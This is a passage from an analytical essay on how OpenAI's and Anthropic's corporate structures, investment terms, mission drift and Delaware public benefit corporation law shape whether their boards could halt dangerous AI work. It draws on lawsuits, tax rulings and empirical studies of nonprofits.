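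Group's board and a majority of its stockholders would normally have to agree to dissolve it, and Group would pay its creditors before its investors received anything. Someone would also have to decide what to do with the trained models. Selling the most capable ones to the highest bidder could defeat the purpose of closing, whereas a charity can safely sell an empty hospital to pay its debts. The directors might have to delete the models or place them with a lab they trusted, and creditors could object to either.

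Dissolving the Foundation while Group carried on would not restrain Group. It would remove the body that appoints Group's directors and houses the SSC, unless another charity took over the Foundation's special shares. An attorney general would have good reason to oppose the dissolution while AGI remains unbuilt, since the Foundation's purpose would be neither fulfilled nor impossible to fulfil.

### The value the Foundation would give up

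In May 2026, one of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in Musk's case that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth an estimated $200 billion. Any serious cutback in frontier AI development would reduce the value of that stake, and the directors would have to explain why the mission justified the loss.

Suppose a halt to frontier training cut the value of the Foundation's stake by three-quarters, from $200 billion to $50 billion. The Foundation would lose $150 billion that it might have spent on safety research, medicine or anything else that helps AGI benefit people. The directors would need to believe that the halt did more for the mission than the lost $150 billion could. The comparison is rough, because the Foundation could not sell such a large holding quickly at the quoted price. If the danger were severe enough, no plausible grant program could compensate for it.

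The lawyer wanted the figure to show how well the nonprofit had done from OpenAI's deals. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who was testifying for Musk, whether OpenAI lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer answered that OpenAI could have had more money if its board had fulfilled its responsibility. But a board that wanted to slow down could use the lawyer's question to argue that, if the mission is not short of money, losing some would harm it less.

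Assuming that Musk's lawyers proved their facts, Schizer's main criticism was that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 and 2025 deals without properly evaluating what it got in return. The same criticism would apply to a board that closed or shrank a $200 billion enterprise on a hunch. The board would need a valuation, the safety evidence, and an honest comparison with less drastic restraints, such as a six-month pause or a release to fewer customers. The Hahnemann board had not even recorded a decision that running its hospital had become unwise.

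With that work done, OpenAI's purpose probably permits its directors to shrink the business drastically, and Toner was right to that extent. The purpose would require this only if the directors had concluded that no milder restraint could keep frontier work from defeating it. The value of the Foundation's stake could not then justify carrying on, because the Foundation may hold wealth only to serve its purpose. Even then, the directors would have to stop only the dangerous work, which they could do by ending the training runs while keeping both organizations alive and the remaining money available for research.

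## Investment terms a board could demand or refuse

The OpenAI Foundation's directors can stop dangerous work only if earlier boards did not sign that power away to raise money. In 2019, OpenAI's first outside investors accepted terms that put the mission ahead of their returns. By 2024, investors were asking the nonprofit to give up some of its protections in exchange for their money.

### Capped returns

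When OpenAI (2019) set up its for-profit arm, it capped investors' returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit owned any return above that. If a first-round investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit $4 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $5 billion.

Investors give up money under such a cap only if the company is extraordinarily successful. If the stake in the example grew to $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. TechCrunch used the same $10 million figure in 2019 to show how late the limit would take effect. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds and negotiated them with each investor. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Sam Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". A fivefold cap,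 for example, would limit the $10 million investor to $50 million.

A cap on investors' returns can also weaken the pressure to launch quickly. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further growth, although one far below it wants growth as much as any stockholder does. Returns above the cap go to the nonprofit, which gives it a financial motive for speed, but it must spend the money on its purpose.

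A cap's main weakness is that later boards can renegotiate it. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would let the first-round cap rise, and in October 2025 OpenAI dropped caps. OpenAI now says all holders own the same type of "traditional stock", but its certificate still allows for other arrangements. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, counts about 5.5 billion authorized preferred shares. Preferred shares often have first claim on the money if a company is sold.

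In return, the nonprofit received a 26% stake and a warrant in 2025. Not for Private Gain compares these with what the nonprofit had before, which was a reported 2% stake and the right to everything above the caps. Suppose the old caps had let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. Leaving aside the 2% stake and the warrant, the nonprofit would have done better under the old terms once total returns passed about $1.35 trillion. If returns reached $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. The new terms pay the nonprofit more if OpenAI is very successful, but less in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the caps. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual crossover point.

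### The warning to investors

OpenAI's 2019 investment papers opened with a large purple box that warned investors about the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements putting the duty to OpenAI's Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". By signing, they gave up much of their ability to sue the board for neglecting their returns.

The warning was less useful against people who could withdraw their money or labor. Reuters, cited by Not for Private Gain, reported in November 2023 that investors were considering suing the board over Altman's dismissal. The signed papers would have helped the directors defend against a lawsuit, but the directors could not have used them to keep staff from leaving for Microsoft or to make anyone invest in the next round.

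The 2019 terms also allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the for-profit arm, and only directors without such stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This protected the board's decisions more directly than the warning did, but it did not cover other business ties. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. As OpenAI described it, the 2019 rule would not have kept them from voting. The restructuring agreements require most of Group's directors to be independent, but Group's own board decides who qualifies.

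### Microsoft's rights after AGI

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to Fortune (2019), it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse a license contrary to the mission. Microsoft therefore accepted that it might have no rights to AGI, the most valuable technology OpenAI could build.

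This limit depended on someone declaring that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI had said its nonprofit board would decide when it had. Because people dispute what counts as AGI, the board could declare it early if it wanted to escape Microsoft, or keep delaying if it needed Microsoft's support. The limit also offered no protection against a dangerous model that fell short of AGI.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified one or through 2030, whichever came first. It would also keep some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI. Analysts at JP Morgan told investors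 that Microsoft could now count on "7 years of runway".

The panel makes it harder for either company to manipulate the declaration, but the nonprofit lost more than it gained. Not for Private Gain says the old exclusion left open the possibility that OpenAI would never commercialize AGI, if that was best for humanity. The SSC can still halt a release, but its approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and Group, so a halt might not bind Microsoft if it already had rights to the model.

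### Non-voting shares and Class N stock

A company can also sell non-voting shares, which give investors a share of the profits but no power to elect directors who favor a faster launch. The protection is incomplete because a large investor can ask for a contractual veto or threaten to skip the next funding round. In a PBC, holders of non-voting stock may also be able to sue over the board's balancing of interests, since the law's 2% threshold for suing is measured in shares rather than votes.

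The Foundation's Class N stock works from the other side, by concentrating power in a holder with a duty to the mission. Anthropic gives a trust a comparable power over part of its board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Class N lets the Foundation alone appoint Group's directors. Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change the article of its certificate that states the mission, or its corporate governance guidelines
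- sell the company or material assets
- issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new stock that vote in director elections
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

*Not for Private Gain* cites the mission article as the source of the safety-only rule, so the Foundation can apparently veto the rule's removal as well.

The Foundation's listed approval rights do not cover ordinary borrowing, new non-voting shares or contracts for computing power. Group could therefore take on heavy financial obligations without the Foundation's approval, unless the deal triggered one of the listed rights. The Foundation could replace the directors who signed, but the contract would normally still bind Group.

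New investment shrinks the Foundation's ordinary stake without affecting its Class N powers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) puts the company's value before the new money at $730 billion. If the Foundation bought no shares in that round, its 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%. Removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would then take roughly 86% of the other stockholders' votes, down from 90%.

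The more serious danger is that the Foundation gives up Class N voluntarily. The memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, even though it shares members with Group's board. California's attorney general would probably get advance notice, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review such a transaction.

### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, investors could turn the money into debt if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. In the spring of 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These reports fit what OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 about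 investors' conditions.

Under the 2019 terms, investors accepted that they might lose money for the sake of the mission. The later terms meant that OpenAI might have had to repay $6.6 billion and do without another $20 billion if the nonprofit kept the old structure.

In the end, the investors got ordinary stock but the nonprofit kept control. SoftBank still committed another $30 billion to the funding round announced in February 2026, while Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. These investors evidently accepted the safety-only rule and the Foundation's power to appoint directors. OpenAI's board probably had more room to bargain over control in 2024 than its original plan suggested, though it might have had less room to keep the caps.

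### What the hospital joint ventures add

American tax law has dealt with a similar problem in hospitals. In the 1990s, some charities that needed money put their hospitals into joint ventures with for-profit companies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had to decide whether those charities still qualified for tax exemption. *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) compares two invented examples.

| Term | Charity that keeps its exemption | Charity that loses it |
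|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Charity chooses three, investor two | Three each |
| Conflict between community health and profit | Directors must put community health first | No such rule |
| Daily management | A company unrelated to either owner | The investor's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract |
| Top executives | The board chooses, and the charity's appointees have a majority | Charity agrees to two people who used to work for the investor |

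The main question is whether the arrangement lets the charity act exclusively for its purpose, with only incidental benefit to the investor. This doesn't require a cap on the investor's returns, and in both examples the owners receive returns in proportion to their contributions. By this standard, OpenAI's board could give up capped returns for a fair price, but it would need a much better reason to give up control.

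The US Tax Court also looked closely at control in *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), where it upheld the IRS's refusal to grant tax exemption to a charity that was a partner in a surgery center. The charity had half the votes, but an affiliate of a for-profit partner managed the center under a long contract, and the court found that the charity had given up effective control. The law firm Honigman warned that this decision and the 1998 ruling cast doubt on many ventures the IRS had previously approved.

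*St. David's Health Care System v. United States* shows that half the votes can sometimes be enough for a charity to keep control. St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, had put its hospital into a partnership with a for-profit company. *The Fifth Circuit's Decision in St. David's Health Care System* (Woods, 2004) explains that in November 2003 a federal appeals court threw out a lower court's ruling in the charity's favor. The appeals court doubted that the right to dissolve the partnership gave St. David's much power, partly because a non-compete clause would have hurt the local charity more than its national partner. But the case went to a jury, which decided in March 2004 that St. David's had not given up control. Mondaq concludes that a charity may need control only over the parts of a venture most closely tied to its purpose.

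That reading helps OpenAI, whose Foundation has its strongest powers over safety. *est of Hawaii*, an older case cited in the IRS ruling, is less helpful. For-profit organizations indirectly controlled a nonprofit through contracts, and the nonprofit did not qualify for tax exemption even though they had no formal control over it and might have charged reasonable prices. Amazon and Nvidia sell computing services or chips as well as investing in OpenAI, so they too could put pressure on it without having any votes.

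These rules don't bind a Delaware court judging directors' duties, and the penalty for breaking them is the loss of a tax exemption. They also fit OpenAI's old partnership structure better than they fit Group, because tax law usually treats a corporation's activities as separate from those of its stockholders. They are still a useful guide to when a charity has lost the ability to put its purpose first.

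### When a board must refuse

A board could adapt the hospital rules into four questions about a proposed investment term:

1. Will the money pay for something the mission needs?
2. If the mission conflicts with the investor's return, do the documents put the mission first?
3. Can directors with no stake in the deal act on that priority without the investor's consent?
4. Could the organization afford the consequences if they did?

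The board should refuse a term if the answer to the second or third question is no for any decision that could defeat the mission, such as whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe. It has more freedom over matters such as the price of shares. The fourth question is a matter of degree, and the board should answer it for all the lab's contracts together, because the lab may be able to afford each penalty but not all of them.

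The October 2024 round mostly passes this test. The money paid for computing power, and while the investment was outstanding, the old operating agreement still put the mission ahead of profit. The board remained free to refuse the conversion. Repaying $6.6 billion would have been hard for a company that was losing money, but that sum was only about 4% of OpenAI's valuation, so new investors or lenders might have covered it. SoftBank's condition then made refusal much more expensive.

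The conversion that OpenAI proposed in December 2024 fails the test because it would have ended both the nonprofit's control of the business and the mission's legal priority over profit. The directors could reasonably have accepted the investors' money in October 2024, provided they had a plan for repaying it. But they should have refused to carry out that conversion, even if the investors had insisted and asked for their money back.

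### The reply that the mission needs capital

OpenAI would answer that a board that turns down too much money will no longer have a frontier lab to govern. Its finances support this. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the $15 billion from its latest round would cover about four months of losses. Investors were also becoming harder to persuade. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target as AI stocks fell.

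The terms of an investment matter even when a charity needs the money. Both charities in the IRS ruling had concluded that they could serve their communities better with more funding, and the IRS described their need in the same words. One still lost its exemption because of what it gave up to get the money.

The need for capital also depends on what the board has already agreed to buy. In October 2025 Altman put OpenAI's total financial obligations at $1.4 trillion over the next few years. At its third-quarter revenue rate, OpenAI would need 35 years to take in that much. A board that approves such commitments will find it very hard to refuse an investor's terms later, so before the directors sign the computing contracts, they need to ask how they would pay for a long pause.

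### A public offering

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed no terms. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that OpenAI must make the S-1 public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Altman said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, because it was focusing on safety. Until OpenAI publishes the S-1, no published offering document shows what would happen to the Foundation's rights.

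The memorandum offers some protection in the meantime, because Group could not weaken Class N for a listing without the Foundation's approval. But if Group left Class N unchanged and sold only shares that do not vote in director elections, it might not need the Foundation's approval for the offering itself. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive.

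The Foundation's board could also demand a new version of the 2019 warning. People who buy shares on a stock exchange do not sign OpenAI's investment papers, so the prospectus would have to tell them that the SSC can halt a profitable release and that Group's directors must not consider stockholders' losses when making safety decisions. OpenAI would have reason to agree, because stockholders who had read the warning would find it harder to claim that the company misled them if a delayed model lowered the share price.

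## How commercial operations pull nonprofits from their missions

Mission drift is a gradual shift in an organization's conduct from its stated purpose toward other goals, usually revenue. A charity can come to serve customers and investors better than it serves its purpose, even if it refuses every bad investment term and keeps control of its business. Directors rarely vote for such a shift, which makes it hard to challenge in court.

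### How drift happens

Suppose a charity opens a restaurant to train former prisoners as cooks. It takes 20 trainees a year, and its board fully supports them.

The restaurant borrows money to expand, and the lender wants to see higher sales before it lends more. The lender has no vote, but the charity cannot easily ignore it because it could not replace the funding. To keep its best cooks, the charity offers them a bonus that rises with profits. Trainees slow the kitchen down, so each one now reduces the cooks' bonuses. Shares would create a stronger incentive than a bonus, because their price also reflects profits that investors expect years from now.

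When a nonprofit's training restaurant expands, it needs an experienced manager, and the board hires one from a restaurant chain. She runs it well and recruits people with similar backgrounds, so after a few years hardly any of the senior staff are there to help the trainees. They see the restaurant's sales every night, but they learn whether former trainees have kept their jobs only if someone phones the trainees a year later. One of the directors also owns the company that supplies the food. Even if he is honest, he may find the case for expansion more convincing than his colleagues do.

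Five years later, the restaurant takes two trainees a year. Its stated purpose has not changed, and every step had a sensible reason.

### The theory of amoral drift

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes how a company can drift even when most of its owners care about more than money. Suppose a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 by causing $60 of pollution damage. Each shareholder gives harm to other people a weight between 0 and 1. A shareholder votes for the clean method if that weight times $60 is more than the $50 of extra profit, which requires a weight above five-sixths.

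Suppose most shareholders would vote for the clean method, and a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company. Each small shareholder knows that one sale will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so none of them feels responsible for the pollution. The bidder can add pressure by threatening to buy out holdouts at a lower price. The shareholders sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty method and gains $30. A bidder with a conscience, however, would lose $50 by buying a dirty company for $150 and cleaning it up. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

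The economists think takeovers cause less drift than they used to. Delaware law now makes it difficult to buy out shareholders at a low price, and common takeover defenses in effect force a shareholder vote. But drift may continue because many directors believe, wrongly in the economists' view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

A hostile bidder could not take over OpenAI Group, because only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint its directors. Hart and Zingales mention that giving a large block of shares to a charitable foundation, as the founder of the brewer Carlsberg did, is one way to protect a company's values. On their theory, OpenAI's values should be fairly safe.

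The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains why protecting a board from stockholders might not keep an AI lab to its mission. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards that protection, but they also gave valuable stakes to "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and technology suppliers the labs could not do without. Like ordinary stockholders, superstakeholders can complain or sell when they dislike a board's decision, but they can also stop work or withdraw computing power.

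The chapter's main example is the OpenAI staff revolt over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Microsoft strengthened the revolt by promising jobs to all the staff, who also had a lot of money at stake. After the dismissal, outside investors considered revaluing OpenAI's shares at zero. A sale of employees' shares that closed a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

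The chapter offers only speculation about the staff's motives. They may have believed that Altman was better for the mission, or trusted him more than they trusted the board. But the chapter's point about bargaining power doesn't depend on their motives. A board that cannot replace its researchers or its computing supplier will find it very hard to overrule them.

One remedy is to pay employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, typically over three years. But someone has to measure safety, and some harms may appear long after the shares have paid out. A company could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. According to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy them.

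### Evidence from other nonprofits

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people. Many began as charities and later sought profits and private investors, so researchers have often checked them for mission drift. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) used rating reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. Its main measure was average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less. Across the industry, the average loan had not grown, and lenders had not moved toward city customers. But lenders that earned more profit per customer tended to make larger loans.

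Their study finds no general drift, and it cannot show that seeking profit caused the larger loans, because larger loans may be more profitable to begin with. Loan size is also an imperfect measure of drift, since a borrower whose business succeeds may come back for a bigger loan even though the lender has served its mission.

Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) provides better causal evidence. California had started paying hospitals extra if they treated many poor patients, which let Duggan compare how different types of hospital responded to the same change. Nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones, and the extra spending did not improve poor patients' health. This shows that charitable status does not make managers indifferent to money, but the hospitals may have behaved this way for decades, so it does not show that they had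 drifted from their missions.

Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014) compared 237 US hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and 0.4 points at the others, but they found no significant difference in death rates, quality of care or the share of poor patients. These results do not show the greater drift from mission that would be expected of hospitals that give up charitable status. Matching the hospitals makes the comparison fairer, but those that converted may still have differed in ways the data did not capture. And if nonprofit hospitals already respond to money, as Duggan found, conversion may have changed little because they already behaved much like for-profit hospitals.

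Evidence on charities that earn more of their income from sales is weaker. Guo's *Charity for Profit?* (2006), a small survey of human-service nonprofits, found that commercial income helped them support themselves but had no significant effect on how well they achieved their missions. The survey relied on the organizations' own assessments, and managers have reasons not to report drifting from the mission.

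Foundation-owned companies are a closer match for OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research finding that these companies do relatively well financially, and that separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers helps keep the pursuit of profit from overriding the mission. OpenAI has little such separation, since most of its directors sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company.

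Together, these studies suggest that money changes what nonprofits do, but that selling goods or services does not always pull them from their missions. The studies are less useful for predicting a single dangerous decision. A microfinance lender can make somewhat larger loans for years and then correct itself, but an AI lab might do irreversible harm with one release.

### The pressures on OpenAI

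Law professors Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray argue in *OpenAI: Governance for Public Good or Private Gain?* that OpenAI has drifted from its purpose. The University of Auckland summarizes their study in *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI added safeguards for its purpose each time it changed structure, but a few key funders, its commercial relationships and its need for capital put pressure on those safeguards. Andhov and Murray distinguish the legal purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from its looser public mission statements, because confusing the two has hidden how far OpenAI has moved.

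As evidence, Andhov and Murray cite Altman's return in 2023 and OpenAI's agreement to supply AI to the US Department of War. Both events fit their account, but the history of one organization cannot show what it would have done without investors. OpenAI might have signed the defense agreement for patriotic reasons, or to influence how the military uses AI.

Andhov also overstates her case when she describes the Foundation as having "no direct control over the commercial operations". The Foundation appoints Group's directors, and the SSC has already asked for delays. Her better argument is that the effectiveness of such powers depends on the board that uses them.

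OpenAI faces most of the pressures in the restaurant example. Investors in its 2024 and 2025 funding rounds made their money conditional on a new structure. It also pays its staff heavily in shares. Interfax-Ukraine reports that this pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of its revenue.

Greg Brockman has an especially large stake. Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports his testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had invested none of his own money. If OpenAI's value fell 1%, he would lose nearly $300 million. Asked whether his stake would be worth significantly more after a stock market listing, he answered, "I'm not sure how those two are connected" (The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*).

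Altman holds no direct stake in OpenAI, so share-based pay does not explain his choices. His case better illustrates how a commercial organization selects its managers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, former directors testified that they removed him partly for "resistance to board oversight". Most of those directors left when he returned, and any later board would know that. The appointment of Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, is some evidence that director selection does not always favor commerce.

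OpenAI can also measure its revenue more easily than progress on its mission. It told investors that its third-quarter sales had grown about 50% from the previous quarter and that about 100 million people now paid for ChatGPT. There is no comparable quarterly figure for whether AGI is becoming more likely to benefit humanity, and one would be very hard to produce.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry that a board might sacrifice investors' money for its mission, which is the opposite of drift. Their title refers to the ice cream maker whose independent board fought its corporate owner over political causes. Governance Intelligence quotes them as seeing a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" between investors and directors at OpenAI and Anthropic. The risk to investors is serious, but OpenAI's investors accepted a structure in which safety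 may cost them money. A Foundation board that accepted such a loss for good reasons would be doing its job.

### Outside interests disclosed at the trial

Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held stakes. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that these stakes included $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company, and $633 million in Stripe, a financial software company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* covers Brockman's interests, and OpenAI Report Card adds those of two other directors. The table lists the main interests.

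| Person | Outside interest | Business with OpenAI | Response to the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Helion, $1.7 billion | A 2024 agreement on future energy, and talks about a larger deal | Says he recused himself "on both sides" in 2024; left Helion's board in March 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Reddit, over $600 million when it listed in 2024; since sold | A content partnership in May 2024 | Says others were in the room and the board would approve final terms |
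| Sam Altman | Cerebras, a chip maker, $3.2 million | A computing contract | Unclear |
| Greg Brockman | Shares in Cerebras and Helion, and part of Altman's family fund | The same Cerebras and Helion deals | Says he told colleagues about his Cerebras shares |
| Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras | The same contract | Unclear |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, a software company | Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" | Unclear |

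These conflicts vary a lot in importance. Reuters puts the Cerebras contract at $10 billion and OpenAI Report Card puts it at $20 billion, but Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is less than a thousandth of Forbes's estimate of his wealth. Helion matters much more because it has no revenue, so a large contract with OpenAI could greatly affect what investors think it is worth. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for the deal, and stepping out of the final vote does not undo that advice.

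Brockman also had apparent conflicts of interest. He held Cerebras shares while urging OpenAI to buy or merge with the company. In 2017, Altman gave him a stake in Altman's family office, and the stake was then worth $10 million. Musk's adviser Jared Birchall wrote at the time that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When a lawyer asked Brockman whether he was loyal to Altman, he replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

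These interests could affect the price of a contract more obviously than a model's release, because their link to the mission is indirect. Companies that sell chips and energy earn more if OpenAI keeps training bigger models, so anyone who owns part of them has another reason to believe that OpenAI must stay at the frontier. Recusal works reasonably well for a single contract, but a chief executive cannot recuse himself from the company's whole strategy.

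### What the Foundation's money can buy

OpenAI can answer that commercial success has given its mission more money. Its leaders said the 2025 restructuring would make the Foundation one of the best-resourced charities in the world, and it has. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, adds that the money went to more than 200 organizations. The Foundation has since approved another $1 billion in about eight months.

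The Foundation's money could pay for independent safety research, outside tests of OpenAI's models, and expert staff and lawyers for the SSC. Safety grants would directly serve OpenAI's purpose, because its certificate lists funding AI research as one way to pursue that purpose.

Andhov and Murray object that the purpose concerns how AI is developed and distributed, and not just the good works that its profits could fund. Hart and Zingales's theory supports them. Hart and Zingales think a company can leave good works to its shareholders when the harm it does is separable from how it makes money, but often it isn't. In their example, if Walmart's shareholders worry about mass shootings, refusing to sell high-capacity gun magazines may work better than donating the profits to gun control. Similarly, if a model is likely to cause a disaster, holding it back would probably do more for the mission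 than selling it and paying for safety research afterward.

More money also doesn't make the Foundation independent, because nearly all of it is in OpenAI shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities have raised concerns about the Foundation's independence and accountability. If many AI safety groups come to depend on the Foundation's grants, some may become more cautious about criticizing OpenAI.

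### From drift to breach

In the restaurant example, the nonprofit drifted from its mission without the board ever voting to cut the number of trainees from 20 to two, so there is no single decision for a court to overturn. To show a breach of duty, a plaintiff would have to find a vote, a contract or a conscious failure to act. Delaware courts can treat a conscious failure to act as disloyalty if directors knew they had a duty to act and chose not to.

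Using the law to stop mission drift is difficult even when the drift is obvious. Hart and Zingales doubt that lawsuits over a mission statement would succeed, because the business judgment rule defeats most suits unless directors enrich themselves or say openly that they are ignoring their goal. A paper summarized on LexBlog warns that even a stricter law on public benefit corporations would miss "sustained commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint".

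OpenAI's safety policies show how hard it can be to identify a specific decision to challenge. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules. In its older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators, but in the new document it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The coalition sees this as a retreat. But the older framework is still in effect, so publishing a weaker one does not prove that OpenAI has stopped using outside evaluators. A decision to cancel outside evaluations before a particular launch would be much easier to challenge.

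The table gives some signs of drift at OpenAI, and the evidence that could turn each one into a claim against its directors.

| Sign of drift | What a plaintiff could challenge | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hold valuable shares | The board's approval of a pay plan | Directors expected it to encourage unsafe launches and approved it to please investors |
| Executives own parts of suppliers | A contract with Helion or Cerebras | Someone with a stake shaped the deal, and the terms were unfair to OpenAI |
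| Safety promises become weaker | A vote to drop a specific safeguard | Directors believed that dropping it would harm the mission |
| The SSC seems to have no staff | The directors' failure to ask for staff | They knew the committee could not do its work and left it that way |

A pattern can still help a plaintiff who has found such a decision, because it may show what the directors knew or wanted. For example, if a board had shortened safety tests before each of its last five funding rounds, its directors would struggle to persuade a judge that shortening them before a sixth was a coincidence.

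## Labs with no charity above them: public benefit corporations

If OpenAI Group's directors drift from the mission, a charity can replace them. Anthropic has no parent charity, so its mission depends on its own certificate of incorporation and on Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs).

A PBC can change its mission more easily than a charity can. It normally needs approval only from its board and stockholders, not from a court, and no attorney general supervises it to protect a charitable purpose.

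### How much the balancing duty demands

Section 362 of the Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect on people other than stockholders, or a "reduction of negative effects", so a lab can name preventing AI disasters as its benefit. The balancing duty in Section 365(a) sets no weights, so boards could differ on whether a danger to the public is decisive or only one factor among many.

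Under Section 365(b), an informed and disinterested decision by either board stands unless no sensible person would approve it. Suppose Anthropic's directors faced the choice in the opening example, studied the staff's findings and voted to launch with extra monitoring. Some sensible people would agree with them, so the law would protect the launch. It would also protect a vote to wait, even if waiting cost $2 billion in sales.

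A plaintiff could challenge the launch by showing that the directors never read the findings or that most of them had a conflict of interest. But neither flaw would require the board to wait, since an informed and disinterested board could vote again and still launch. The balancing duty requires restraint only when the evidence of danger is so strong that no sensible person would go ahead.

Section 365(c) also makes a conflict of interest harder to prove, because a director's stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict unless it would in an ordinary corporation. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the price of its November public offering. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, they would together lose about $7.5 billion. Courts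 usually think stock gives directors of an ordinary company a good reason to look after stockholders, but in a PBC it gives them a personal stake in one of the interests they are supposed to balance.

The same section limits the consequences for directors who fail to balance at all. Unless they had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, their failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under Sections 102(b)(7) and 145. Section 102(b)(7) lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 145 lets a company cover its directors' legal costs. Directors who ignored the public benefit would therefore probably pay nothing. A court could still order them to reconsider, but an order issued after the launch would be of little use.

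### The price of a lawsuit

Section 367 lets stockholders sue over the balancing duty only if they hold a minimum amount of stock. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, points out that Delaware sets no such minimum for stockholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary corporation. In this respect, adopting a public benefit makes a company harder to sue.

Anthropic's listing made the minimum shareholding needed to sue much easier to meet. Before it, plaintiffs needed 2% of the shares, which would cost $40 billion in a company worth $2 trillion. Now they need only $2 million of stock, or about 18,000 shares at the 19 November opening price of $111.50. A few employees or a small foundation worried about safety could now bring a case that only very large investors could have brought before.

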